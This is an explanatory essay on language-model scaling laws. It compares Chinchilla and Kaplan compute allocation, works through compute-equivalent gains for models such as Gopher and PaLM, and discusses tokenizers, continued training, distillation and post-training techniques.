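In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined the fixed-compute method, which many developers use because it needs only simple curve fitting. The valleys are not true parabolas. Unless α and β are equal, one side is steeper than the other, so the lowest point of a fitted parabola lies slightly off the real minimum. With DeepMind's published constants this bias is small, about 4 percent even when the tested sizes run from a sixteenth of the best size to 16 times it. A larger error can arise when researchers misjudge the best size and most of their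 test models fall on one side of it. If the guess gets worse as compute budgets grow, the exponent will be wrong too. The published curves from DeepMind and two other developers show signs of this problem.

The same work also contains evidence less favorable to the formula method. While checking their software, Czech and colleagues fitted the formula to 217 of DeepMind's recovered runs, all below 10²¹ FLOP. They got an α of 0.35 and a β of 0.46, which imply a parameter exponent of 0.57. At Gopher's budget, these constants give an optimal model size of about 124 billion parameters, with only six training tokens per parameter.

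The choice of runs seems to explain much of the difference. Besiroglu and colleagues also got a β of about 0.45 when they put the five outlying runs back, and they judged that result still consistent with 20 tokens per parameter, though with more uncertainty. The direct test cannot distinguish between the 72-billion and 124-billion figures, because the constants behind both predict that Chinchilla would beat Gopher.

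### Proportional growth

Experiments beyond these 400 runs also support growing parameters and tokens at similar rates. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the fixed-compute experiment on two other datasets, with four budgets each. The exponent for parameters was 0.50 on C4, a collection of web text, and 0.53 on computer code from GitHub. Czech and colleagues list exponents from many later studies. The Chinese company DeepSeek measured 0.45, 0.52 and 0.58 on three text datasets, and the Allen Institute for AI measured 0.46 for the transformer in its OLMo project. Porian and colleagues' corrected version of the OpenAI experiment also gave an exponent close to 0.5.

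The differences between these exponents matter over long extrapolations. With an exponent of 0.45, a hundredfold increase in compute raises the best number of tokens per parameter by a factor of about 1.6. With 0.58, it falls by about half, and under Kaplan scaling it would fall by a factor of eight. The results for text support increasing both parameters and tokens in roughly similar proportion as compute grows, but they differ on whether the ratio should slowly rise or fall. The pattern is weaker outside text, where published exponents range from 0.37 for a vision model to 0.78 for one trained on proteins.

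Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, offer a theoretical reason for equal growth. They argue that the loss from limited training falls as the inverse cube root of the number of tokens. They attribute this to the softmax, the function that turns a transformer's scores into probabilities, which slows learning as the predictions sharpen. They also argue that the loss from limited size falls in inverse proportion to the network's width and to its depth. When a developer scales both together, the number of parameters, N, grows as the cube of the width, so this loss falls as the inverse cube root of N. That makes α and β both one third, which implies equal growth.

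If the theory is right, these exponents should hold for a wide range of text and network designs. The best ratio should not, because it depends on the coefficients in front of the two terms:

D/N = (c_D/c_N)³,

where c_D measures how much loss comes from limited training and c_N how much comes from limited size. Because of the cube, a 26 percent rise in c_D relative to c_N doubles the best number of tokens per parameter. Liu and Gore found that the formula fitted both DeepMind's runs and a separate set of models called Farseer, though they excluded DeepMind's least-trained models as outside the theory's range. They present the idea as a hypothesis that needs more testing.

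Growing model size and training data in equal proportion may also stop being optimal at scales far beyond the experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight curve in their data and warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large models.

### Twenty tokens per parameter

The best ratio of tokens to parameters appears to depend on the training text. As Besiroglu and colleagues note, DeepSeek found that better data calls for larger models and fewer tokens per parameter. Its exponent for how parameters should grow with compute rose from 0.45 with an early version of its dataset to 0.52 with a later one. This is possibly because the model learns more from each token of cleaner text, so the error due to limited training shrinks faster and extra parameters become relatively more useful.

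*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives a lower ratio of about 10 to 12 tokens per parameter on two newer collections of filtered web text. The ratio did not change noticeably with compute, which supports growing model size and data in proportion. But it also stayed about the same when the researchers selected training documents by different methods, so data quality does not fully explain the lower figure. It could also come from a different tokenizer, optimizer or network design.

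The best number of training tokens per parameter depends heavily on the tokenizer, because tokenizers differ in how much text they put in each token. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,300 models at Meta, varying the number of bytes per token (a byte is roughly one English letter). For English, the best amount of training text was about 60 bytes per parameter, almost regardless of how they divided it into tokens. That is about 13 tokens per parameter with a common modern tokenizer, which averages 4.57 bytes per token, and about 60 with one token per character. They counted only the parameters in the main part of the network, so their figures are not exactly comparable with DeepMind's.

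The best ratio of training bytes to parameters also varied by language, from 58 for French to 96 for Russian. Russian letters take two bytes each in the standard encoding, so the same information occupies more bytes. When Limisiewicz and colleagues padded English with meaningless bytes until it was twice as long, its best ratio rose from 62 to 91. Bytes and parameters still grew nearly in proportion as compute increased. The researchers therefore advise developers who change tokenizers to keep the ratio of bytes to parameters the same.

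Even with the data and tokenizer fixed, the answer depends on the formula that researchers use to extrapolate. DeepMind's formula assumes that more text lowers the loss of a small model by as much as that of a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, also at Meta, tested this on the Farseer runs and found that increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the two separate benefits combined. They proposed

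L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k,

which is DeepMind's formula when k equals 1. On 134 training runs of their own, the average error in predicting much larger models fell from 5.2 percent to 0.7 percent. On the Farseer data it barely fell, from 2.5 to 2.3 percent.

With the constants fixed, the extra exponent k does not change the best split, because whatever minimises the sum in brackets also minimises any positive power of it. But fitting the new formula gives different values of A, B, α and β. Videau and colleagues report that the best ratios from the two formulas differ a hundredfold at the compute used for the largest models, and that their formula matches the measured ratios more closely. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) describes a similar problem with a formula that includes batch size. The best model size from that formula agreed with the one from a direct fit of DeepMind's formula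 only over a narrow range of budgets.

Researchers still commonly use 20 tokens per parameter as a reference point, even when they doubt it is the best ratio for their own models. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), for example, uses it to define a standard amount of training but notes that the ratio came from a different model family, optimizer, tokenizer and mix of data.

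A moderate error in the ratio of tokens to parameters wastes little compute. Czech and colleagues found that the fixed-compute method overestimated the best number of tokens for Meta's largest Llama 3 model by about 60 percent, compared with the formula method. They estimated that an error of this size would waste 6.5 percent of the training compute. But with the corrected Chinchilla constants, a ratio ten times too high or too low would require about 60 percent more compute at Gopher's budget. For runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues could narrow the best ratio only to between 4 and 40 tokens per parameter.

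## How much training compute did the correction save?

Under the corrected version of DeepMind's formula, the developers of the largest models of 2020 to 2022 could have reached the same loss with between a third and three fifths of the compute they used, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.6 to 3. DeepMind's original constants give larger gains, of about 3 to 6. Estimates as high as 14 are for a model that follows Kaplan scaling exactly, and nobody is known to have trained one at that scale.

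Each of these figures is the compute used to train a model the old way, divided by the least compute that would reach the same loss with the best split between parameters and tokens.

### The calculation for Gopher

Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which the 6ND rule converts to 5.04 × 10²³ FLOP. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, its two penalties are

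size penalty: 406.4/(2.8 × 10¹¹)^0.34 = 0.052

training penalty: 410.7/(3 × 10¹¹)^0.28 = 0.251.

Gopher's predicted loss is therefore 0.303 above E, the loss of a perfect predictor. The training penalty is almost five times the size penalty, so Gopher had far too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on.

The next step is to find the cheapest run that also ends 0.303 above E. At the best split, α times the size penalty equals β times the training penalty, so the size penalty should make up β/(α + β) of the total, or 45 percent, which is 0.137. The training penalty makes up the remaining 0.166. Turning these back into a model size and a number of tokens gives

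N = (406.4/0.137)^(1/0.34) ≈ 16 billion parameters

D = (410.7/0.166)^(1/0.28) ≈ 1.3 trillion tokens.

This run would take 1.28 × 10²³ FLOP. Dividing Gopher's 5.04 × 10²³ by that number gives a gain of 3.9.

The estimated saving depends on the constants in the scaling law. DeepMind's paper rounded them, and the program that fitted them stopped too early, so there are three sets to try: the rounded constants, the unrounded ones, and those from a fit run to completion.

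| Constants | Gopher's loss above E | Cheapest matching model | Its training tokens | Its compute (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 0.303 | 16 billion | 1.3 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | 3.9 |
| Published, unrounded | 0.274 | 23 billion | 1.2 trillion | 1.6 × 10²³ | 3.1 |
| Corrected | 0.182 | 47 billion | 0.89 trillion | 2.5 × 10²³ | 2.0 |

The corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues halve the estimated gain, mainly because they imply that a shortage of text caused less of Gopher's loss, so more text would have helped it less. At 300 billion tokens, the part of the loss due to limited text is 0.132 with the corrected constants, compared with 0.251 with the published ones. The corrected figure deserves more weight because its constants fit the training runs better and agree with DeepMind's other two estimates of the best model size.

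Even so, a gain of 2.0 is less precise than it looks. The least compute that reaches a given loss rises steeply as the loss approaches E. If R is the loss above E, then

least compute ∝ 1/R^(1/α + 1/β),

and the exponent is 6.5 with the published constants and 5.6 with the corrected ones. A one percent reduction in R therefore takes about six percent more compute. This is why a difference of a few hundredths in loss can be worth a doubling of the budget. It also means that small errors in the predicted loss matter a great deal. If Gopher's real loss was 0.01 higher than the corrected formula predicts, the gain would be 2.7 and not 2.0.

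### Actual models and the published rule

Gopher was DeepMind's choice of size, and it was smaller than the 2020 advice called for. Gundlach and colleagues converted the advice of Kaplan and colleagues into explicit formulas for any budget C in FLOP:

N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27.

These give a model of about 800 billion parameters trained on 120 billion tokens at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, DeepMind's count of Gopher's compute. The same calculation then gives a gain of 14 with the published constants, 10.5 with the unrounded ones and 6.5 with the corrected ones.

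However, it is somewhat unclear what the 2020 rule recommends. Hoffmann and colleagues took it to mean 4.7 billion parameters at 10²¹ FLOP, whereas the formula above gives 7.7 billion. Extending their reading to Gopher's budget with the same exponent gives about 485 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, which lowers the gains to about 7 and 3.4.

The table applies the calculation to five real models and to both readings of the rule at Gopher's budget. Google published PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, in 2022 and probably trained it before its developers knew of the correction.

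| Training run | Tokens per parameter | Gain, published constants | Gain, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| PaLM | 1.4 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| LaMDA | 1.2 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Gopher | 1.1 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 0.5 | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| Kaplan scaling, 485 billion parameters | 0.4 | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| Kaplan scaling, 800 billion parameters | 0.15 | 14 | 6.5 |

The choice of baseline matters about as much as the choice of constants. For Gopher's budget, switching from the published constants to the corrected ones roughly halves the gain, and switching the baseline from the strictest version of the rule to the model DeepMind built cuts it by a factor of more than three. The models developers built are the right baseline for estimating how much compute they wasted, and the gain is about twofold for most of those models. The larger figures measure how much a developer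 would have wasted by following the 2020 formula exactly.

These gains measure how much less compute the new method needs to match an old model. We can also estimate how much more the old method would have needed to match Chinchilla. Suppose developers had kept training every model on about 300 billion tokens and used all their extra compute on parameters. With the corrected constants, they would have needed about 2.2 trillion parameters and 6.7 times Chinchilla's compute to reach its loss. No number of parameters would have been enough with the published constants, because the training penalty for 300 billion tokens is 0.251, which is more than Chinchilla's whole loss above E (0.247).

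With the same corrected constants, the correction cuts the training compute needed to reach Gopher's loss by a factor of 2.0 and the compute needed to reach Chinchilla's loss by a factor of 6.7. The saving therefore depends on scale, and it grows as the target loss gets lower.

### Why the gain shrinks and then grows

The cost of a bad split depends only on how far the model is from the best size for its budget. Let k be the ratio of the actual size to the best size, so that k = 10 means a model ten times too large, trained on a tenth of the text it should have had. Compared with the best split, the size penalty is smaller by a factor of k^α and the training penalty is larger by a factor of k^β. Putting this into the loss formula gives

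gain = [(β × k^(−α) + α × k^β)/(α + β)]^(1/α + 1/β).

With the published constants, correcting the size of a model that is twice the best size reduces the training compute needed by a factor of only 1.16. The factor is 4.3 for a model ten times the best size and 14 for one 25 times the best size. Correcting a model that is too small also saves compute, by a factor of about 1.5 for a model a third of the best size.

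Under Kaplan scaling, k changes with the budget. The 2020 rule increases the number of parameters as C^0.73, while the best size, calculated from the published constants, increases as C^0.45. The ratio of the recommended size to the best size therefore grows as C^0.28, or by a factor of about 3.6 for every hundredfold increase in compute. At very small budgets, the recommended model is too small. As the budget grows, its size reaches the best size and then exceeds it.

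Gundlach and colleagues wrote this out as a single function of compute. They assume that DeepMind's published formula is correct, work out the loss of a model built to the 2020 rule, and divide its compute by the least compute that would reach the same loss:

M(C) = 1.85 × 10⁻²⁰ × C × (28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756)^6.512.

The two terms in brackets are the size penalty and the training penalty of the model that follows Kaplan scaling. As compute rises, the size penalty falls quickly because most of the compute goes into parameters, while the training penalty falls very slowly. The power of 6.512 and the constant in front convert the resulting loss into the compute that the best split would need to reach it.

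| Training compute (FLOP) | Size under Kaplan scaling | Best size | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 9 million | 28 million | 1.5 |
| 6 × 10¹⁸ | 180 million | 180 million | 1.0 |
| 10²¹ | 7.7 billion | 1.8 billion | 1.8 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 50 billion | 5.8 billion | 3.7 |
| 5.76 × 10²³ | 800 billion | 32 billion | 14 |

The gain disappears at a training budget of about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, where the two rules recommend the same model. This figure is uncertain because it depends on the constants used and on how the 2020 rule is read. DeepMind's reading of that rule, compared with its envelope estimate, gives about 10²⁰ FLOP instead. Both budgets are thousands of times smaller than those of the largest models of the time.

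At large budgets the function rises without limit. It passes 10 at a little over 2 × 10²³ FLOP, less than the budget for GPT-3, and reaches about 46 at 10²⁵. Gundlach and colleagues describe the gain as below ten across much of the range of compute in current use, which is true for most training runs but not for the largest. They also offer a simpler approximation for large budgets, which omits the size penalty and has the gain growing roughly as the square root of compute. At 10²³ FLOP the penalty is only 13 percent of the total in brackets, but that total is raised to the power of 6.5, so omitting the penalty lowers the estimated gain from 7.3 to 3.0.

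The gain would not have grown this way for a developer who had not followed the rule. PaLM used eight times as much compute as GPT-3, yet the corrected constants give almost the same gain for both, 1.7 and 1.6. Google had raised the number of training tokens to about 780 billion, which kept PaLM's ratio of tokens to parameters close to GPT-3's. If the best ratio is roughly constant, as most later measurements suggest, a developer who stays at 1.5 tokens per parameter misses it by about the same factor at every scale and wastes about the same share of its compute. The gain grows with scale only if the old practice moves further from the best ratio as budgets rise, as happens with Kaplan scaling or with training every model on 300 billion tokens.

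### Why the published estimates disagree

Published figures for the gain range from less than 2 to about 4, but they do not measure the same thing.

The 2023 forum post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* estimated the gain at a factor of four or more by "eyeballing it". This estimate is close to the 3.9 that DeepMind's published constants give for Gopher, but about twice the corrected value. The post appeared before Besiroglu and colleagues found the mistakes in DeepMind's fit.

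*Algorithmic progress in language models* calculated a gain that rises from a factor of 1.75 for a model on the scale of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to a factor of 4 for one on the scale of PaLM. The researchers chose PaLM as the upper end because developers of later models such as GPT-4 probably already knew about the correction. They wrote loss functions for Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling, found the lowest loss each allowed for a given compute budget, and calculated how much compute Chinchilla scaling would need to match the Kaplan minimum.

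At PaLM's budget, about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, Gundlach's function gives a gain of about 26, more than six times the estimate of 4 in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Most of the difference probably comes from the baseline. The 2020 paper gives a rule that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute, and also a separate formula for loss in terms of model size N and dataset size D. Minimising that loss for a fixed compute budget C = 6ND gives a model size that grows only as C^0.56. At PaLM's budget, the resulting model would have roughly 440 billion parameters and train on just under a trillion tokens, fairly close to PaLM itself. The 0.73 rule would have called for between 1.4 and 2.3 trillion parameters, depending on how it is read. *Algorithmic progress in language models* describes GPT-3 and PaLM as close to what Kaplan scaling recommends, which makes sense only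 if the paper used the loss formula. Its estimate of 4 is therefore close to the 3.6 that PaLM's actual size and training tokens give with the published constants.

The minimum losses from the two formulas are also not directly comparable, because OpenAI and DeepMind fitted them to different text with different tokenizers. The 2020 formula gives a loss of about 1.58 at PaLM's budget. DeepMind's formula gives losses above 1.69 at any budget, so a literal comparison would have no answer there. The researchers presumably put the two formulas on a common scale, but they do not explain how in their description. Gundlach and colleagues avoid the problem by using DeepMind's formula to evaluate both allocations.

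The November 2026 revision of the paper gives a headline gain of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which it uses as the typical budget of a notable model in 2023. This figure is close to the estimate of 4 at PaLM's scale only by coincidence, since it applies to a budget nearly 200 times smaller and to a stricter version of Kaplan scaling. It also relies on DeepMind's rounded constants, and using the corrected ones lowers it to about 2.4.

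With these differences removed, the estimates are fairly consistent. For four of the five models that developers built, the corrected constants give a compute saving of a factor of 1.6 to 2. For the fifth, Megatron-Turing NLG, the factor is nearly 3. The published constants give factors about twice as large. Strict Kaplan scaling gives still larger ones, by an amount that depends on the compute budget. Gundlach's function therefore estimates the saving from switching scaling rules, not what any particular laboratory saved.

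### What the estimates leave out

All of these gains are calculated from fitted curves. Nobody has trained a 47-billion-parameter model on 890 billion tokens with Gopher's other settings to see whether it matches Gopher. The only direct comparison at that scale is between Chinchilla and Gopher, and the two differed in more than size.

DeepMind's paired test of two smaller models at 10²¹ FLOP isolates the effect of the split between parameters and data much better, but the formulas predict little difference at that scale. The predicted advantage of the smaller model in the pair is equivalent to only about 11 percent of the compute with the corrected constants and 24 percent with the published ones. The test supports the direction of the correction but doesn't establish whether the gain at Gopher's scale was a factor of two or four.

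The measured losses of Gopher and Chinchilla suggest that the total improvement was bigger than the corrected formula predicts. On web pages from the Pile, Gopher's loss was 0.691 bits per byte and Chinchilla's was 0.667. At around four and a half bytes per token, that is a difference of about 0.07 nats per token. The formula predicts a difference of 0.026 with the corrected constants and about 0.05 with the published ones. This comparison is loose because the formula was fitted to different text. Chinchilla's newer optimizer and any overlap between its training text and the test could also account for part of the excess. The measured gain also depends on the kind of text. On books from Project Gutenberg, Chinchilla's advantage was 0.108 bits per byte, more than four times its advantage on web pages.

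Results on individual tasks vary even more. Chinchilla and Gopher tied on PIQA. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people answer wrongly, Chinchilla scored 43.6 percent without being shown any examples, against 29.5 percent for Gopher. To express these differences as compute, researchers would need to know how quickly scores on each test rise as models trained in the old way get larger, and two models are not enough to show that.

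The calculation also counts only training compute, so it omits the savings from using a smaller model. A 47-billion-parameter model that matched Gopher would need about a sixth as many operations per token after training. It would save about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP in training, and the same amount again in inference after processing roughly 540 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that a smaller model also takes less memory, needs less compute to fine-tune, and can run on smaller hardware. For a widely used model, these savings could outweigh the saving in training.

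The new split saves compute but needs more text. According to the corrected constants, matching Gopher would take about three times as many tokens as Gopher used, or more than four times as many according to the published ones. Neither figure includes the work of collecting and filtering that text. The formula also assumes that the extra tokens are new and as useful as the rest, but DeepMind was already near the limit of some of its sources. In 1.4 trillion tokens of training, Chinchilla went through DeepMind's collection of web pages 1.24 times and through Wikipedia 3.4 times. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to runs that used less than one full pass through the data, so they did not test how much repeated text is worth.

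## Why could the gain be taken only once, and only in new training runs?

Each compute budget has one best split between parameters and training text. A developer who switches to it uses less compute on every later training run than under the old practice, but cannot save more by adjusting the split again. Nearly all of the saving came from new runs, because a finished model keeps its number of parameters. Developers could have trained their existing models on more text, which by one estimate would have taken less compute than starting again, but those models would still have needed as much compute to run as before.

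### The flat bottom of the curve

The table shows the results of DeepMind's loss formula at Chinchilla's training budget of 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP, using the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues. The last column is the compute-equivalent gain still available from moving to the best split.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss above the minimum | Gain still available |
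|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 billion | 5.4 trillion | 294 | 0.019 | 1.92 |
| 37 billion | 2.7 trillion | 74 | 0.005 | 1.18 |
| 58 billion | 1.7 trillion | 29 | 0.0005 | 1.02 |
| 73 billion (best) | 1.3 trillion | 18 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 91 billion | 1.1 trillion | 12 | 0.0005 | 1.02 |
| 146 billion | 670 billion | 4.6 | 0.005 | 1.19 |
| 292 billion | 340 billion | 1.1 | 0.020 | 1.94 |

The bottom row is close to Gopher. Halving that model's size and doubling its text would have reduced the available gain from 1.94 to 1.19, so even a rough correction would have captured most of the saving. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, a perfect split between model size and text would have saved less than 0.1 percent of its compute. The constants are uncertain, but even if the best size was 124 billion parameters, as one of the fits by Czech and colleagues implies, the gain left for Chinchilla was only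 about 1.14.

The gain shrinks this quickly because it depends on the square of the error. If k is the actual model size divided by the best size, then near the minimum

ln(gain) ≈ (α + β)/2 × (ln k)².

Halving the error on a logarithmic scale therefore removes about three quarters of the remaining gain on the same scale.

Real models show a similar pattern. In *Cerebras-GPT*, Dey, Gosal and colleagues (2023) trained seven models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter and fitted a curve of loss against compute. They compared this curve with Pythia, a family of models all trained on about 300 billion tokens. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia, at 25 tokens per parameter, had a loss only 0.3 percent above the curve. The 2.8-billion model, at 107 tokens per parameter, was 1.8 percent above it, and the 1-billion model, at 300, was 3.5 percent above. The last two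 models therefore used about 1.4 and 1.9 times the compute needed to reach their losses, while the corrected formula predicts 1.3 and 1.9.

The comparison is imprecise because Pythia also differed from Cerebras-GPT in its network design and tokenizer. GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model trained on roughly 25 tokens per parameter, had a loss about 1.2 percent above the extended curve. Differences of a percent or less could therefore easily have causes other than the ratio of tokens to parameters.

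### A higher level but the same rate

With the best split, the part of the loss above E falls roughly as C^−0.18, where C is training compute, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. A developer whose models are always four times too large gets a parallel line at a higher loss. Correcting the ratio moves the developer to the lower line, and after that the loss falls with compute at the same rate as before.

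If the gain is twofold, effective compute doubles when a developer adopts the Chinchilla correction, then grows only as fast as the compute budget. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models grew 4.1-fold per year. At that pace, a twofold gain equals about six months of budget growth, and a threefold gain about nine months.

Efficiency can keep rising only if researchers keep finding new improvements, and the combined gain from these may be smaller than their separate gains suggest. Gundlach and colleagues tested this on small models. They measured the gain from each change between an LSTM, the network type that transformers replaced in language modelling, and a modern transformer. Multiplied together, the separate gains come to a factor of 21.7, but making all the changes at once gave a gain of only 7.9.

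### Why the gain appears to keep growing

Measured against Kaplan scaling, the gain from the correction grows with the size of the training run, which is one objection to calling it a single step. The function that Gundlach and colleagues derived gives a 7.3-fold gain at 10²³ FLOP and a 12.4-fold gain at 4.1 × 10²³ FLOP, after one year's budget growth. An analyst who used Kaplan scaling as the reference would record a 70 percent improvement in efficiency that year, but one who compared each new model with a model already trained at the best ratio would record none.

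Gundlach and colleagues make the same point about a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained on ever larger budgets. The efficiency of these models rises by about 63 percent per year relative to LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of two relative to dense transformers. A high measured rate therefore does not guarantee that developers are improving on the methods they already use.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes uses this argument against Epoch AI's estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. In Byrnes's example, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold between 2018 and 2025 only because training runs have grown. Epoch AI's method would count this tenfold increase as algorithmic progress of about 39 percent per year.

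This is a good criticism of using the trend as a forecast. The growing gap does measure how much more compute developers would need each year without the discovery, but it grows only because budgets grow. If budgets stopped rising, this part of the measured progress would stop too, and a forecaster who had attributed it to a series of new inventions would overestimate future progress.

How far the criticism reaches depends on which later improvements also grow with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* disputes the constant factor of two for mixture-of-experts models. It cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰. In both studies, the gain rose with compute. If either study is right, the series of models in the example would show some growth even against dense transformers. The ratio correction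 does not depend on these estimates, because a model that already has the best split cannot gain from changing it.

### Were there other mistakes to correct?

Later work suggests that the scaling rule was not the only mistake in training settings, although Byrnes describes the settings as otherwise always close to optimal.

The clearest case is the learning rate, which developers commonly lower to a tenth of its peak over a training run. Hoffmann and colleagues also tried lowering it to zero, but found little difference and slightly preferred a tenth. *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) found instead that, with a well-chosen peak rate, lowering the rate in a straight line to zero gave better results across a range of model sizes, batch sizes and datasets. A model with 610 million parameters reached a lower loss with 80 tokens per parameter on this schedule than with 200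 on the usual one. It used 60 percent less compute, a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency.

Part of that gain comes from the choice of comparison. A model trained on 200 tokens per parameter is well past the best ratio for its compute budget, so lowering its loss with more text takes a lot of compute. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a developer free to choose a larger model could have matched the 200-token result on the usual schedule with about 1.6 times the compute of the 80-token run. The benefit also grows with the amount of text, which may be one reason DeepMind saw so little benefit. Bergsma and colleagues estimate that Llama 2 7B, a Meta model trained on 286 tokens per parameter, could probably have used less than half the compute.

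Other corrections were much smaller. Dey and colleagues tested a method called maximal update parameterization, which adjusts the starting values and learning rate of each layer to the network's width. Developers can then tune these settings on a small model and reuse them on a large one. The method lowered the loss by 0.4 percent on average, which on the Cerebras-GPT curve is equivalent to about 7 percent of the compute, but the loss was slightly higher at two of the five model sizes.

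A developer can take each of these gains only once too, but pretraining clearly still had room for improvement after 2022. In the record OpenAI published in November 2026, loss fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after that, according to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham. These figures combine the effects of larger budgets, better data and better methods, so they do not show how much of the recent fall came from correcting mistakes.

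### Why a finished model stays too large

DeepMind could not have turned Gopher into Chinchilla. Training changes the values of a model's parameters but not their number, so Gopher would always have 280 billion. Of the two parts of the correction, a smaller model and more text, DeepMind could have applied only the second to Gopher.

The learning rate also makes it harder to extend a finished run. The rate is low by the end of a run, so further training changes the model slowly. Raising it again speeds up learning but undoes some of the improvement that came from lowering it, and the developer then has to use more compute to lower it a second time. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should decide a model's size and training length before they start.

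The loss formula gives a rough minimum for the cost of rescuing Gopher, if we ignore this problem and treat the extra text as part of one well-planned run. With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's loss is 0.157 above E. Gopher's size penalty is 0.050 and will not change, so its training penalty has to fall from 0.132 to 0.106. Solving

2,085/D^0.366 = 0.106

gives D ≈ 542 billion tokens. Gopher had already trained on 300 billion, so it would need another 242 billion. Each costs 6 × 280 billion operations, for a total of about 4.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

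| Constants | Chinchilla's loss above E | Extra tokens for Gopher | Extra compute (FLOP) | Cost relative to a new Chinchilla run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 0.247 | 447 billion | 7.5 × 10²³ | 1.28 |
| Published, unrounded | 0.227 | 388 billion | 6.5 × 10²³ | 1.11 |
| Corrected | 0.157 | 242 billion | 4.1 × 10²³ | 0.69 |

Under the published constants, DeepMind would have done better to train a new model than to continue training Gopher. But with the corrected constants, continuing would have taken about 30 percent less compute than training Chinchilla, not counting the compute already used for Gopher. It would also have needed far less text than Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens.

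This result is sensitive to the loss gap between the two models. The gap is about 0.026 by the corrected formula, but the measured gap on web pages was nearer 0.07, and some of that probably came from Chinchilla's better optimizer. If Gopher had to lower its loss by 0.05, it would need about 800 billion more tokens, which would take 2.3 times the compute of a new Chinchilla run. Restarting the learning rate would add to the compute needed in every case.

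Even the version of continued training that needs the least compute leaves a model that takes a lot of compute to run. At two operations per parameter, Gopher needs 560 billion operations for every token it processes and Chinchilla needs 140 billion. With the corrected constants, continuing to train Gopher saves 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP in training. The extra compute needed to run the larger model would cancel that saving after about 430 billion tokens, which is fewer than either model would have been trained on.

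An oversized model becomes a sensible size if its developer trains it for long enough. By DeepMind's envelope estimate, 280 billion parameters is the best size for a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP, 17 times the compute used for Gopher, on 5.9 trillion tokens. A developer with that much compute could train an existing model of that size further and get close to the lowest loss possible with that compute, although a new run with a learning rate schedule planned for its full length would probably do better.

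### Continued training and distillation

Developers do train finished models further, usually to improve them in a particular subject. Davidson and colleagues estimate that, in one case, further training on carefully cleaned scientific and technical text used about 10 percent of the original training compute. The gain was about fivefold on science and engineering benchmarks and more than 67-fold on mathematics. The improvement came from the choice of text, and the model's size did not change.

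A developer can get around the fixed size of a large finished model through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the large model's output. In the example Davidson and colleagues examined, training a small model on a larger model's detailed explanations gave a gain of about ten on a range of benchmarks and took about 2.5 percent of the small model's training compute.

The owner of an oversized model could therefore transfer some of its ability to a smaller model that is cheaper to run. But the smaller model in this example had already been pretrained, and the 2.5 percent excludes both that pretraining and the training of the teacher. Distillation is thus mainly a way to save on inference. Byrnes suggests that it explains most of the roughly threefold yearly fall in the cost of running a model of a given quality.

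### Improvements that work on finished models

Many other improvements need no new pretraining. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques that developers apply after the main training run. On at least some benchmarks, most of these techniques helped as much as multiplying training compute by more than five, and many helped as much as multiplying it by more than 20. Fine-tuning, which is brief additional training, typically used less than 1 percent of the original training compute, whereas making up for Gopher's undertraining would have taken between 81 and 149 percent.

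| Technique | Gain | One-time cost, share of training compute | Cost of each use, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Fine-tuning a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Generating 100 answers and using a second model to choose the best | More than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
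| Fine-tuning on human examples and preferences | More than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | About 0.31% | Unchanged |

These gains are much larger than the gain from the ratio correction, but narrower. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every kind of text in the Pile, whereas fine-tuning on human preferences greatly improved one ability and did nothing for many others. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of five on one benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the training compute. They also have little confidence in any single estimate, because they took their data from papers that were not designed to measure such gains.

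Some of the estimates also include part of the Chinchilla gain. The figure for tool use comes from Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, even though GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much compute. GPT-3 was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. With the corrected constants, a smaller model trained on more text could have reached GPT-3's loss with about 1.6 times less compute. Compared with that model, the gain from tool use would be more than about 12-fold instead of more than 20-fold.

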